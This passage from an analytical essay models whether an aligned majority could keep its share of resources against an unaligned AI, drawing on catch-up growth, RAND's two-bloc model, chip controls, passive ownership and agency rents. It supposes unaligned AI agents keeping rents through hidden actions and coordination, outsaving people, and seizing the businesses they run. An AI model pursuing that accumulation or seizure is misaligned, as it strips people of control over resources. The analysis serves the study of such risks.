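The last row roughly corresponds to a 10% relative gap when technology doubles every year. Faster growth therefore weakens catch-up unless copying speeds up too. A follower that discovers nothing itself ends up 1/φ years behind, or 20 years if φ is 5%. A 20-year lag leaves the follower's technology at 67% of the leader's level if the leader's technology improves by 2% a year, but at only 2% of that level if it improves by 20% a year.

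A constant gap in technology can also keep reducing the follower's share of resources. In the AK model, where machines build more machines, a side with 67% of its rival's technology produces 67% as much with each machine. Ignoring depreciation, its relative growth-rate gap δ is 33%, and a 99% majority lasts 20 doublings. In this model, copying would have to close the technology gap completely, or nearly so, to stop the loss.

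### How fast countries have caught up

The best-known estimate of φ comes from comparing regions within countries. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*, compared the 48 contiguous American states, using personal income since 1840 and output since 1963, and found clear evidence that poorer states caught up. They estimated that the gap closed by about 2% a year, and found much the same rate among 73 European regions since 1950. At that rate, half of a gap closes in 35 years.

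Copying may explain only part of this catch-up. Poor regions also catch up by accumulating capital, which earns more where it is scarce. Barro and Sala-i-Martin could explain convergence among American states through capital accumulation alone only if returns to capital diminish very slowly, so the gradual spread of technology is a plausible second cause. Growth accounting suggests that convergence between countries since 1980 came more from capital and skills than from productivity. Rival sides might also share less with each other than American states do.

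Whole countries have caught up more slowly than regions. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) compared countries' incomes with their growth over the following ten years. Incomes moved apart at 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995, but converged at 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. At that rate of convergence, half of a gap takes a century to close. With φ at 0.7%, even a growth disadvantage of 1 percentage point would leave a follower at 24% of the leader's level.

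Kremer and colleagues connect the change to poorer countries' policies and institutions, which had become more like those of rich countries. They found that among countries with similar policies and institutions, poorer ones had been catching up all along.

Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, dispute that anything important changed. They allowed each country its own long-run income level, to account for lasting differences that researchers cannot observe. With this adjustment, they found that 88% of countries were converging towards their own levels, at a pace that had been fairly stable for decades. They attribute the apparent shift to a statistical bias that varies over time.

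In the catch-up model, a side with a lasting disadvantage also converges, but towards a level below its rival's. Acemoglu and Molina's method can detect that kind of convergence, while a simple comparison of rich and poor countries can miss it. The 2% rate is therefore a better guide to φ than the 0.7% rate, though neither measures copying alone.

A follower can also gain on a leader because the leader falls back. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026) estimates that about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from countries near the top falling back towards what their investment, demographics and skills could support. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) attributes the catch-up since the mid-1990s mainly to faster growth in poorer countries. These findings cover different periods and could both be right. But an aligned side that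 is behind cannot count on its rival falling back.

Catch-up growth has varied widely in recent years. The World Bank's *The post-pandemic recovery* reports that the income gap between low-income countries and advanced economies widened by about 10% between 2019 and 2025. But China's income per head rose from 29.2% to 33.5% of the American level between 2021 and 2026, according to interest.co.nz. Measured in logarithms, China's income gap with the United States shrank by about 2.4% a year.

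New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they once did. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) summarises measurements by the economists Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. Poor countries got the internet about six years later than rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years later. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how heavily they use a technology once it arrives has widened. So a follower can know about a technology, and even own some of it, long before it gets the same economic benefit.

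### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research institute RAND, modelled whether copying would still work after artificial general intelligence. A leading bloc and a following bloc both have AI that can do any human job. The model tracks three gaps between them, all in logarithms: *T* for the quality of their technology, *D* for how widely they deploy AI, and *H* for hardware such as chips and data centres. With some letters changed to avoid confusion with earlier symbols, the equations are

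d*T*/d*t* = *a*₁ + *f* *T* + *b* × min(*D*, *H*)

d*D*/d*t* = *a*₂ + *c* *T* − *m* *D* − *q* × max(*D* − *H*, 0)

d*H*/d*t* = *a*₃ + *r* *Y* − *n* *H*,

where *Y* is the gap in income per person. The terms *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ give the leader a temporary head start. The table explains the others.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if copying shrinks it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
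| *b* | How much a bloc learns from using AI | 0 to 1 |
| *c* | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| *m* | How fast the follower catches up in using AI | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| *q* | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *r* | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| *n* | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | 0.10 to 0.37 |

If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, *Y* equals *T* + *D*, or *T* + *H* when hardware is scarce. If they respond slowly, the gap in capital per person counts for 30% of *Y* and lags behind the other gaps.

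Whether the follower catches up after the head start ends depends on two feedback loops. In the first, better technology leads to wider use, and wider use leads to better technology. With plentiful hardware, the gaps shrink to nothing only if *f* is negative and

|*f*| × *m* > *b* × *c*.

In words, copying and catch-up in use must together outweigh the loop between technology and use. If *f* is −0.2 and *m* is 0.2, the leader pulls away for good once *b* and *c* both exceed 0.2. Slow investment makes the income gap grow later but doesn't change this condition.

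The second loop matters when hardware is scarce. A richer leader buys more hardware, uses more AI, learns more and becomes richer still. If capital adjusts quickly, the gaps then close only if *f* is negative and

|*f*| × (*n* − *r*) > *b* × *r*.

If capital adjusts slowly, it becomes part of the feedback loop, and the combined effect of technology, hardware and capital on one another must be dampening. Scarce hardware can therefore slow a leader at first but later preserve its lead, because only the leader can afford to relieve the shortage.

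Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every coefficient at random from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
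| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Overall, the follower was on course to catch up in 21% of runs, and the leader became at least 100 times richer in 51%. In the other 28%, the gaps were set to widen, but the income gap had not reached 100-fold by year 20. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up, because that depends on the feedback loops.

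Sytsma makes clear that these percentages are not forecasts. They depend heavily on the parameter ranges. Any positive *f* makes the gap grow without limit, and 62.5% of the range for *f* is positive, so the follower could catch up in at most about 37.5% of runs. The ranges for *b* and *c* also favour divergence. Even with plentiful hardware and the strongest catch-up forces in the table, about 65% of random draws of *b* and *c* would be too large for the follower to catch up.

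The upper limit for *f* is thus the most important number. Sytsma supposed that AI researchers would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for technology overall, and that a quarter of the extra speed would stay exclusive to the leader. These assumptions put the limit at about 0.5. If only a tenth stayed exclusive, the limit would be about 0.2, which still leads to divergence, but more slowly. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive *f*. In 80 others, the hardware loop caused the gap, and in two, the loop between technology and use did.

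The equations are also linear, so copying does not get easier as the gap grows very large. Sytsma notes that if catch-up strengthened with the size of the gap, some runs that now diverge forever would settle at a very large but finite gap.

### Adding an efficiency penalty to the model

Sytsma assumes that alignment succeeds in both blocs and carries no efficiency penalty. We can add a penalty by assuming that the leader is unaligned and that alignment lowers the annual growth rate of the follower's technology by *p*. This penalty acts like the head-start term *a*₁, except that it never fades. Without the feedback loops, the technology gap settles at *p*/|*f*|, as in the simple catch-up model.

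The loop between technology and use makes the gap larger. With plentiful hardware, setting the first two equations to zero gives

*T* = *p* / (|*f*| − *bc*/*m*).

The loop in effect slows copying from |*f*| to |*f*| − *bc*/*m*. Suppose *p* is 0.02, *f* is −0.15, *m* is 0.2 and capital adjusts quickly. Without feedback, the aligned side's income settles 12% below its rival's. It settles 26% below if *b* and *c* are both 0.1, and 61% below if both are 0.15. If both exceed about 0.17, the gap never stops growing. A penalty that looks harmless when copying works well could therefore become decisive if each side learns modestly more from using its own AI.

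If *f* is positive, feedback can keep an aligned side ahead despite its growth penalty, provided it starts far enough ahead. Ignoring deployment and hardware, its lead grows whenever the natural logarithm of the lead is above *p*/*f*. If *p* is 0.02 and *f* is 0.1, its technology must be more than about 22% better than its rival's for the lead to grow. The same feedback would make a follower fall further behind, as in the models where growth speeds up with size.

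### Would automated research be harder to copy?

In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that rivals can copy the leader. The leader has to make difficult discoveries that others can then imitate, as Japan and China did during decades of rapid growth. AI companies have struggled to keep secrets. Just publishing a graph of how OpenAI's o1 model improved with more computing made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train models on the outputs of any AI that a company sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

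Economic incentives would spread technology further. If American companies led in AI, most of the workers, factories and raw materials they needed would be abroad. Their AI might direct German workers in German factories to build better robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. A government could forbid its companies to sell AI services abroad, but they would lose revenue and might lose customers to foreign competitors. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop copying, and he is unsure how hard that would be.

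Research done by AI might leak less than research done by people. An AI researcher cannot resign and take what it knows to a competitor, and a company could run all its research on a few closely guarded machines. Davidson also asks whether companies could instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy new technology, but leaves the question open. Secrecy protects methods better than products, because a company has to let a new robot out of the laboratory to earn money from it, and a follower with capable AI could then reverse-engineer the robot much faster than human engineers could.

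Even if all knowledge spreads, slow adoption can leave a follower far behind. Coefficient Giving calls the years when AI speeds up growth in rich countries a "detachment window" for poor ones. In its model, machines take over a growing share of tasks, and poor countries follow the same path with a fixed delay. The economic gap widens when growth in rich countries speeds up, even though the delay stays the same.

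The delay depends on how expensive machines are compared with workers. A robot that costs $50,000 a year is worth buying in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, where a worker costs $2,000. If the ratio of machine cost to wages is ten times higher in one country than in another, and machine costs halve every three years, the first automates about ten years later. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, have less reliable electricity and do more physical work, which AI has so far automated less.

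Coefficient Giving's central case has a ten-year delay, and growth reaches 18% a year under full automation. After 25 years, average income in developing countries other than China is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. Ten years of growth at 18% would produce a similar gap, since 1.18¹⁰ is 5.2. At 2% growth, the same delay would reduce income by 18%. The roughly fivefold gap persists if growth remains fast everywhere, and closes if the acceleration turns out to be temporary.

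An aligned side with 99% of the world's resources would have plenty of capital and electricity, so most of these causes of delay would not apply to it. But the arithmetic would apply if safety checks delayed each new technology. At 18% growth, a six-month delay would reduce output by about 8%.

### What small budgets can match

AI models have spread much faster than most technologies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from 2024 and 2025 that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often matched expensive proprietary models in less than a year. In the catch-up model, a follower that did no research of its own and stayed one year behind would have a catch-up rate (φ) of 100%, about 50 times the rate for American states.

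Fogelson and colleagues asked whether developers with small budgets could keep this up. They compared a developer with a fixed budget to a leader whose spending on computing grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective computing power grows exponentially for both, but faster for the leader.

Whether the performance gap closes depends on how one measures performance. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the same limit. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Suppose the leader's computing power grows as *B*^*t* and the other developer's as *A*^*t*. Their logarithms, *t* ln *B* and *t* ln *A*, still move apart, but the ratio of these logarithms is constant, so taking logarithms again gives a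 constant gap.

A cheap model can therefore catch up with a better one on one measure of an ability and stay behind on another. A programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours cares about how often it succeeds on tasks of that length, and a cheap model will eventually succeed nearly every time. But a programmer who wants an AI to finish the longest possible tasks alone will always gain from a better model. Similarly, a cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, but a bigger computer may still beat the phone.

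Whether a follower's growth catches up depends on which kind of ability limits production. If running a factory only requires AI above a certain level of ability, a follower's factories eventually work as well as the leader's, but if each improvement lets AI manage longer and more complex projects, the leader keeps an advantage. Even a tiny lead would matter in contests where the best system takes everything, such as a race for unclaimed territory. Gaps that eventually close can also widen first, and a leader might use that period to gain a permanent advantage.

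An aligned side is in a better position than a developer with a fixed budget, because its budget can grow as fast as a rival's. If safety measures raise the computing power each model needs by 20%, the aligned side has 83% as much useful computing as an equally rich rival. While the two budgets grow at the same rate, its models stay a fixed distance behind on measures that rise with the logarithm of computing power, such as the number of nines in a model's reliability. This gap would widen without limit only if lower output also slowed the growth of the aligned side's budget.

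### Chip controls

Governments already try to slow the spread of AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. Fogelson and colleagues argue that these controls can preserve a lead in abilities that have no upper limit. For other abilities, the controls only delay a rival whose chips and algorithms keep improving, however slowly. A dangerous ability that requires only a fixed level of skill, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, would eventually become available to developers with small budgets.

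*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post introducing Sytsma's report of the same name, argues that a follower can match a leader's models without matching its economy. A bloc with equally good models but fewer chips can run fewer copies of them, so it would do less work with the same knowledge. In Sytsma's model, it would also learn less. The post is responding to the release of DeepSeek-R1 by a Chinese company in January 2025, which seemed to show that controls could not stop a follower from catching up.

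Sytsma tested how well a follower could slow a leader by imposing restrictions once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package limited the leader's research, hardware and learning from use. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap within the 20 years, it prevented that gap in only 11.5% when better AI sped up AI research, compared with 92.8% when it did not. Restrictions aimed only at the spread and use of the leader's AI, even at full strength, prevented the gap in fewer than 1% of cases when better AI sped up AI research and fewer than 20% when it did not.

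Acting before the gap reached fivefold worked better, especially when research was speeding itself up. An aligned majority that still controlled most of the world's chip factories would be able to restrict an unaligned rival much more easily than one that waited until it had fallen behind.

### What the aligned side cannot copy away

Copying can close a gap in knowledge, but it doesn't remove the recurring expense of using that knowledge safely. If a rival invents a better battery, the aligned side can learn the recipe and make batteries that work just as well. But if it also pays for a second AI to check the one that runs its battery factory, the checking adds to the cost of every battery.

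Suppose the aligned side loses 2 percentage points a year because it discovers less, and another 0.5 points because safety measures reduce what it can reinvest. Copying acts only on the first part, so the total gap in logarithms after *t* years is

*g* = (0.02/φ)(1 − e^(−φ*t*)) + 0.005*t*.

The table shows the aligned side's resources relative to its rival's, as a percentage of the starting ratio, when φ is 5%.

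| | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, no safety penalty | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Copying, with safety penalty | 54% | 41% | 5.5% |
| No copying, with safety penalty | 29% | 8% | Almost 0% |

For the first few decades, slower discovery accounts for most of the loss. After 80 years, the safety penalty has caused more of it, although the penalty began a quarter as large. A 99% majority lasts about 840 years with copying and 184 without, but only removing the penalty would make the majority permanent.

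Some knowledge is useless to the aligned side even when it is freely available. If the rival's advantage comes from a type of AI that nobody knows how to align, a perfect copy would be another unaligned AI. A model trained on the rival's outputs could also be unaligned if it picked up the rival's aims along with its skills. And if people refuse to use a method because it is cruel or dangerous, they gain nothing by learning how it works. The strategy-stealing assumption fails in these cases because the aligned side cannot use the rival's strategy for its own ends.

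Copying also helps the unaligned side. An aligned majority with 99% of the world's researchers would probably make most of the discoveries, and a small rival could use them without doing the research itself. An open exchange of technology would then remove the majority's research advantage but leave its safety penalty in place. If the aligned side shared less, it would keep more of that advantage, but it would have more trouble spreading good safety methods among its own members.

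Copying can reduce the penalty itself only when developers share those methods. When one company finds a cheaper way to monitor its AI, as Anthropic did by reusing signals from inside the model, every other aligned developer can adopt it. Each then pays only what the best known method costs, which could be far less than its own method would have cost but is still more than zero.

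## Earning the market return by owning capital

Copying cannot remove the recurring cost of running AI safely, but the aligned side can avoid part of it by owning businesses that others run. A passive owner holds claims on production, such as shares, and earns the return without managing anything, as many people already do through pension funds. If the aligned side owns the same fraction of every business in the world, its wealth grows at the average return on all capital, minus what it consumes and what others take from it. The lower efficiency of its own AI then affects it only by lowering that average.

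### Why both sides would earn the same return

The argument relies on a rule about investment funds that the economist William Sharpe made famous. Passive investors hold every asset in proportion to its market value, so before costs they earn the market's return. The remaining assets must therefore be in the same proportions, so the other investors who own them also earn the market's return on average.

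Suppose aligned AI runs 99 units of production that grow at 4% a year, and unaligned AI runs 1 unit that grows at 5%. If the aligned side owns 99% of each and the unaligned side owns the remaining 1%, both earn the average return of 4.01%. This average rises as the faster-growing production becomes a larger share of the total. After about 460 years, unaligned AI runs half of all production and the average return is 4.5%, but the aligned side still owns 99% of everything.

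To reach this position, the unaligned side has to sell most of its fast-growing business and accept stakes in slower ones, so it will want a good price. Suppose everyone expects the business to grow at 5% for ten years and at 4% afterwards. It is then worth about 10% more today than an ordinary business of the same size. At that price, the seller's share of the world's wealth rises once, from 1% to 1.1%, and then stays there because both sides earn 4%.

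But if the seller can use the money to start another business that grows just as fast, it can collect the 10% again every ten years, which restores a growth gap of about 1 point a year. Buying shares therefore protects the aligned side better when the advantage belongs to a particular business than when it belongs to the AI that founds new ones.

### How consumption replaces the efficiency penalty

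If both sides earn the same return, the side that saves more gains share. Suppose everyone earns 20% a year, people consume 2% of their wealth each year, and the unaligned AI consumes nothing. The aligned side's wealth then grows at 18% and the unaligned AI's at 20%, so the relative gap δ is 10%, the same as with a 10% growth penalty. If the aligned side starts with 99% of the wealth, it keeps its majority for 66 doublings, or about 230 years.

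The gap in percentage points equals the difference in spending rates, so δ is larger when returns are low. The table shows this for people who consume 2% of their wealth a year.

| Return on capital | Relative gap (δ) | Aligned share after 44 doublings, from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 10% | 82% |
| 100% | 2% | 98% |

Fast growth helps the aligned side here because the economy reaches the limit set by the Sun's energy before modest spending adds up over many years. This holds only if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth. If they instead spend a tenth of their income, δ is 10% whatever the rate of return.

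An unaligned AI might also consume some of its wealth now, for example by making paperclips if it wants them. If it spent 1% of its wealth a year this way, the growth-rate gap would halve. But it could postpone all of this spending, while people could not postpone all of theirs.

### When the loss happens only once

Christiano considers a case in which people devote a tenth of their resources to the long run, while the AI devotes everything it has. People then have 9.9 units working toward the long run against the AI's 1, so the AI's share of long-run influence rises from 1% to about 10%. He regards this as a one-time loss that does not change how the competition works afterwards.

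He is right if the tenth of their wealth that people set aside earns the market return and they reinvest all of it. Even if they spend everything else, the ratio of that tenth to the AI's wealth stays at 9.9 to 1, so the aligned share settles at 91%. If they set aside only 1%, the aligned share still settles at just under half.

Spending also causes a one-time loss if it grows more slowly than wealth does. Suppose people earn 5% a year and each year spend a fixed amount equal to 2% of their initial wealth. They could fund this forever by setting aside 40% of their wealth. The other 60% would keep pace with the AI, and their odds would fall from 99 to about 59. If their spending rose by 3% a year, however, they would need to set aside everything, and their wealth would grow at only 3%. The loss compounds whenever spending keeps rising in proportion to wealth, as when someone always spends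 a fixed fraction of a growing fortune.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, questioned Christiano's view in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Dai doubted that the loss would happen only once, and argued that even one such loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value if people would care more about the long run after reflecting on it. The size of the loss depends on how much people set aside for the long run. If they set aside only a thousandth of their resources, the AI's share of influence would rise from 1% to 91%.

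Christiano replied that he was more worried about people handing resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A series of such transfers could continue the decline even if nobody spent too much.

### Why the most patient end up with the capital

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey guessed that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved a version of this for an economy where households differ in patience and cannot borrow. In that economy's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

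The result follows from diminishing returns. Suppose one household will postpone consumption for a return of 3% a year, while the others require 4%. The patient household keeps saving until the extra capital pushes the return down to 3%. The others think 3% is too little, so they spend their capital until they have none left.

Mitra and Sorger (2013) strengthened the result in *On Ramsey's conjecture*. They showed that when time is continuous, as in Ramsey's own model, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time, whatever the starting distribution. In versions that divide time into separate periods, wealth can instead move in cycles or chaotically, and in one example even the most patient household keeps returning to zero capital.

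Wages protect impatient people in Becker's model, but they could shrink to a tiny fraction of output if AI did all the work. Borrowing can also remove this protection. Mitra and Sorger cite Truman Bewley's 1982 result that, in an economy without borrowing limits, the consumption of everyone but the most patient falls to zero after a finite time.

If machines build machines, saving no longer pushes the return down, and everyone's wealth can keep growing. In the standard model of saving, an owner without wages then chooses to let wealth grow at

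(*r* − ρ)/γ,

where *r* is the return, ρ is the rate at which the owner discounts the future, and γ measures how strongly the owner prefers steady consumption to consumption that starts low and ends high. Suppose the return is 20% and both sides discount the future by 1% a year. If γ is 1 for the AI and 2 for people, the AI's wealth grows at 19% and theirs at 9.5%. A 99% majority then lasts only about 13 doublings, although the two sides are equally patient. People who expect to be vastly richer in thirty years have good reason to spend some of that wealth now, and an AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible in the end does not.

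### How mistaken beliefs lose money

Investors can also fall behind by making bad bets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) finds that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on any future event, whether an investor survives in the long run depends only on patience and beliefs. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys this research, including Alvaro Sandroni's 2000 work on how investors with correct expectations fare against others.

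For events that repeat independently, a survival index combines the two traits:

ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where β is the weight an investor gives to next year's welfare relative to this year's, *p* is the true probability of each outcome, and *q* is the probability the investor believes. The sum is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Investors with a lower index than someone else eventually lose almost everything.

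Suppose investors bet every year on an event with a 50% chance of happening. The AI knows the true chance, but people believe it is 60%. The sum is 0.02, so their mistake hurts them about as much as consuming an extra 2% of their wealth each year, and a 99% majority lasts about 225 years. If people believe 51% instead, the sum is only 0.0002 and the majority lasts about 23,000 years, because the loss grows with the square of the error.

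*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) also found that selection is slow in a more realistic model. Investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate cannot survive forever against otherwise identical investors who are right, but in the calibrated model they disappear extremely slowly. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor with badly mistaken beliefs can come to dominate the market. Survival in that model also depends on attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley's simpler rule assumes that total resources are bounded, so it fits an economy near its physical limits better than one that is still growing.

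These results suggest that spending is a bigger risk to the aligned side than poor judgement. The aligned side can also avoid betting altogether, because someone who holds a fixed fraction of every asset earns the market return whatever they believe. People would therefore lose nothing by being worse forecasters than an AI unless they tried to beat the market.

An owner's survival is also different from the survival of the businesses they own. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner, which finds that under uncertainty, companies that aim to pay shareholders the most valuable stream of dividends almost surely fail eventually, while some that hold on to their money survive. After enough time, nearly all the surviving companies are ones that did not aim to maximize the value of their dividends. A passive owner who reinvests dividends can still do well, but the managers who remain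 may be the ones least inclined to pay any.

The rule that the most patient savers end up owning everything can fail when people die. In a model by Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), some people die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience varies at random. A thrifty parent may have a spendthrift child, so no family keeps everything. An AI that copied its goals exactly would not have this problem, so the random variation that spreads wealth among human families would help the AI gain wealth relative to all of them.

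### Trammell and Patel's forecast

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to an economy that AI has fully automated. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because diminishing returns to capital limited the growth of the largest fortunes. They expect that limit to disappear once robots can replace workers, so that the largest fortunes keep growing faster than the rest.

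Ownership of capital is already much more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public shares probably well over 0.9. About 42% of Americans own no shares at all. The poorest half holds about half of its wealth in housing, which contributes almost nothing to an automated economy.

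Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, and balance growth against the risk of ruin. For that balance they point to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so fully accounts for volatility drag. An owner must also bind later owners to the same behaviour, because a family that spent its fortune could almost never recover. Trusts can already do this to some extent, and AI might make it easier.

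Foundations could serve as the fund that never spends, but American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel call this rule close to meaningless in an economy where returns are many times higher than 5%. That is true when the foundations' rivals are humans who spend as much, but an AI that spends nothing would grow 5 points a year faster, whatever return both earn. Foundations that started with 99% of the wealth would lose their majority to it in 92 years.

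The economist Brian Albrecht replied that the essay mixes several things that are hard to separate, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and differences in investment returns. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he particularly disputes the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

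Other critics accept the economic reasoning but reject its premises. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows if people remain the main owners of capital, can still make sensible investment decisions, and live under a legal system that respects property on any scale. He sees no reason to expect any of these conditions to hold. He points out that Trammell and Patel count charitable trusts among the patient owners of the future but leave out AI systems, which could be even more patient. He thinks that if AI systems could legally own property, they would end up with all the capital even if nobody broke the law.

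Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raised a related objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that people who know less than the AI systems around them cannot buy a fair share of each kind. Kulveit credits the argument to Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Millidge concedes that people could live off their shares in an AI economy, and that this is perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective.

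### Returns that outsiders cannot buy

Passive owners earn the average return only if they can buy a share of everything. Trammell and Patel observe that much economic growth comes from small new companies that expand quickly by taking customers from older ones. The gains during that expansion go mostly to founders, early employees and large private investors. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that insiders want to keep secret and outsiders cannot assess.

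If unaligned AI earned 22% on businesses closed to outsiders while everyone else earned 20%, the growth gap would be 2 points. Together with consumption of 2% of wealth, that gap would end a 99% majority in about 115 years. AI might also narrow the gap, since Trammell and Patel think it could make secret technology easier to value and small investors' savings easier to pool, though they doubt the rich would lose their advantage entirely.

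In Guerdjikova and Quiggin's (2019) model, some investors can trade only a limited set of assets, so they cannot bet on or insure against particular events. They all survive if they have correct beliefs, equal patience, and sets of assets that nest inside one another. Being unable to share some risks therefore does not by itself drive an investor out of the market, though earning a lower average return every year is a different handicap.

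Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, challenges Sharpe's rule on the ground that companies issue new shares and buy back old ones. Even investors who own the whole market must therefore trade regularly to keep owning it, and those who trade with them can profit. Existing owners lose no value when a company sells new shares at a fair price, because they then hold a smaller fraction of a larger company. But if the company gives the shares to its managers, the owners lose exactly what the managers gain.

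### Fees and rents that AI agents keep

Money that passes to the unaligned side does far more damage than money that people consume, because it raises the rival's wealth as well as lowering their own. Suppose both sides earn the same return and a fraction *m* of the aligned side's wealth goes to the unaligned side each year. The aligned share then falls as

*x* = *x*₀ e^(−*mt*).

The aligned side's share now falls fastest while that side is rich, because there is more to take from it. The table compares the two kinds of loss.

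| Yearly loss, as a share of aligned wealth | Years a 99% majority lasts if people consume it | Years it lasts if the unaligned side receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 680 |
| 1% | 460 | 68 |
| 2% | 230 | 34 |
| 5% | 92 | 14 |

Owners who do not run their businesses themselves need agents to do it, and agents can keep something for themselves. Christiano had warned that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals would slowly take control of society's direction away from people. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this does not fit what economists know about agents. Agents earn extra income, called agency rents, when the people who hire them cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. In that case, if AI doubled what people gained, it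 would also double what they lost to their agents, and they would still be better off.

He also doesn't think that cleverer agents are necessarily worse. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are still modest. His example is a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help managing a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do better with less capable advisers.

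Hanson's argument is reasonable on the question of whether people become worse off in absolute terms. But rents that stay proportional to wealth can still decide which side ends up with most of it. If capital earns 20% and unaligned agents keep a tenth of that, they receive 2% of the aligned side's wealth every year. If they save it all, an aligned side that starts with 99% of wealth loses its majority in 34 years, even though its own wealth grows more than 400-fold. Hanson accepts that AI systems that earn an income might save it and eventually control most capital, but treats this as a separate and well-known concern.

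The size of the rents therefore matters a great deal, and so does who receives them. Payments for electricity and chips cover real costs, and fees to aligned AI stay on the aligned side. Competition between agents would also keep rents low. But Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to control, such as hidden actions, a lack of close substitutes, and easy coordination between agents. Many copies of one AI model could meet all of these conditions if their owners could not follow their work.

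### Does buying shares strengthen the rival?

An unaligned AI with little capital can grow faster by borrowing. Suppose it owns 1 unit of capital, can earn 22% a year, and borrows 9 units at the market return of 20%. It earns 2.2 units and pays its lenders 1.8, keeping 0.4, a 40% return on its own capital. The growth gap rises from 2 percentage points to 20. If it kept borrowing nine times its own wealth, its share of the world's capital would grow from 1% to 10% in about 12 years, and it would then manage all the capital in the world.

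If the lenders instead held shares that passed on the full 22% return, they would earn as much as the AI, and the AI's own capital would grow at 22% instead of 40%. The aligned side should therefore prefer owning shares to lending, and it should worry about banks that turn ordinary savings into loans for companies whose shares the public cannot buy.

Even if investors receive their fair share of the profits, investing in businesses run by unaligned AI gives that AI more to control. Investors who want the highest return would move their money into those businesses, and production run by aligned AI might shrink much faster than in the example where each kind of business grows only by reinvesting its own profits. If the aligned side had 99% of all wealth but kept half of it in businesses run by unaligned AI, it would be left with 49.5% if the AI successfully seized those businesses. A growth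 gap of 1 percentage point would take centuries to reduce its share that much.

An extra percentage point of return a year makes up for only about a 1% annual chance of losing the investment, or a smaller chance if the lost assets go to the rival. Spreading the money among many businesses would not reduce this risk if the same AI ran them all.

Moral objections also limit passive ownership. People who refuse to let their own AI lie or cause suffering may not want to profit from a company whose AI does. If they exclude such companies, they earn less than the market return whenever those companies do better than average, and the growth gap reappears. Including those companies lets them keep up with the market, but it also means funding methods they reject.

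### Whether property would remain secure

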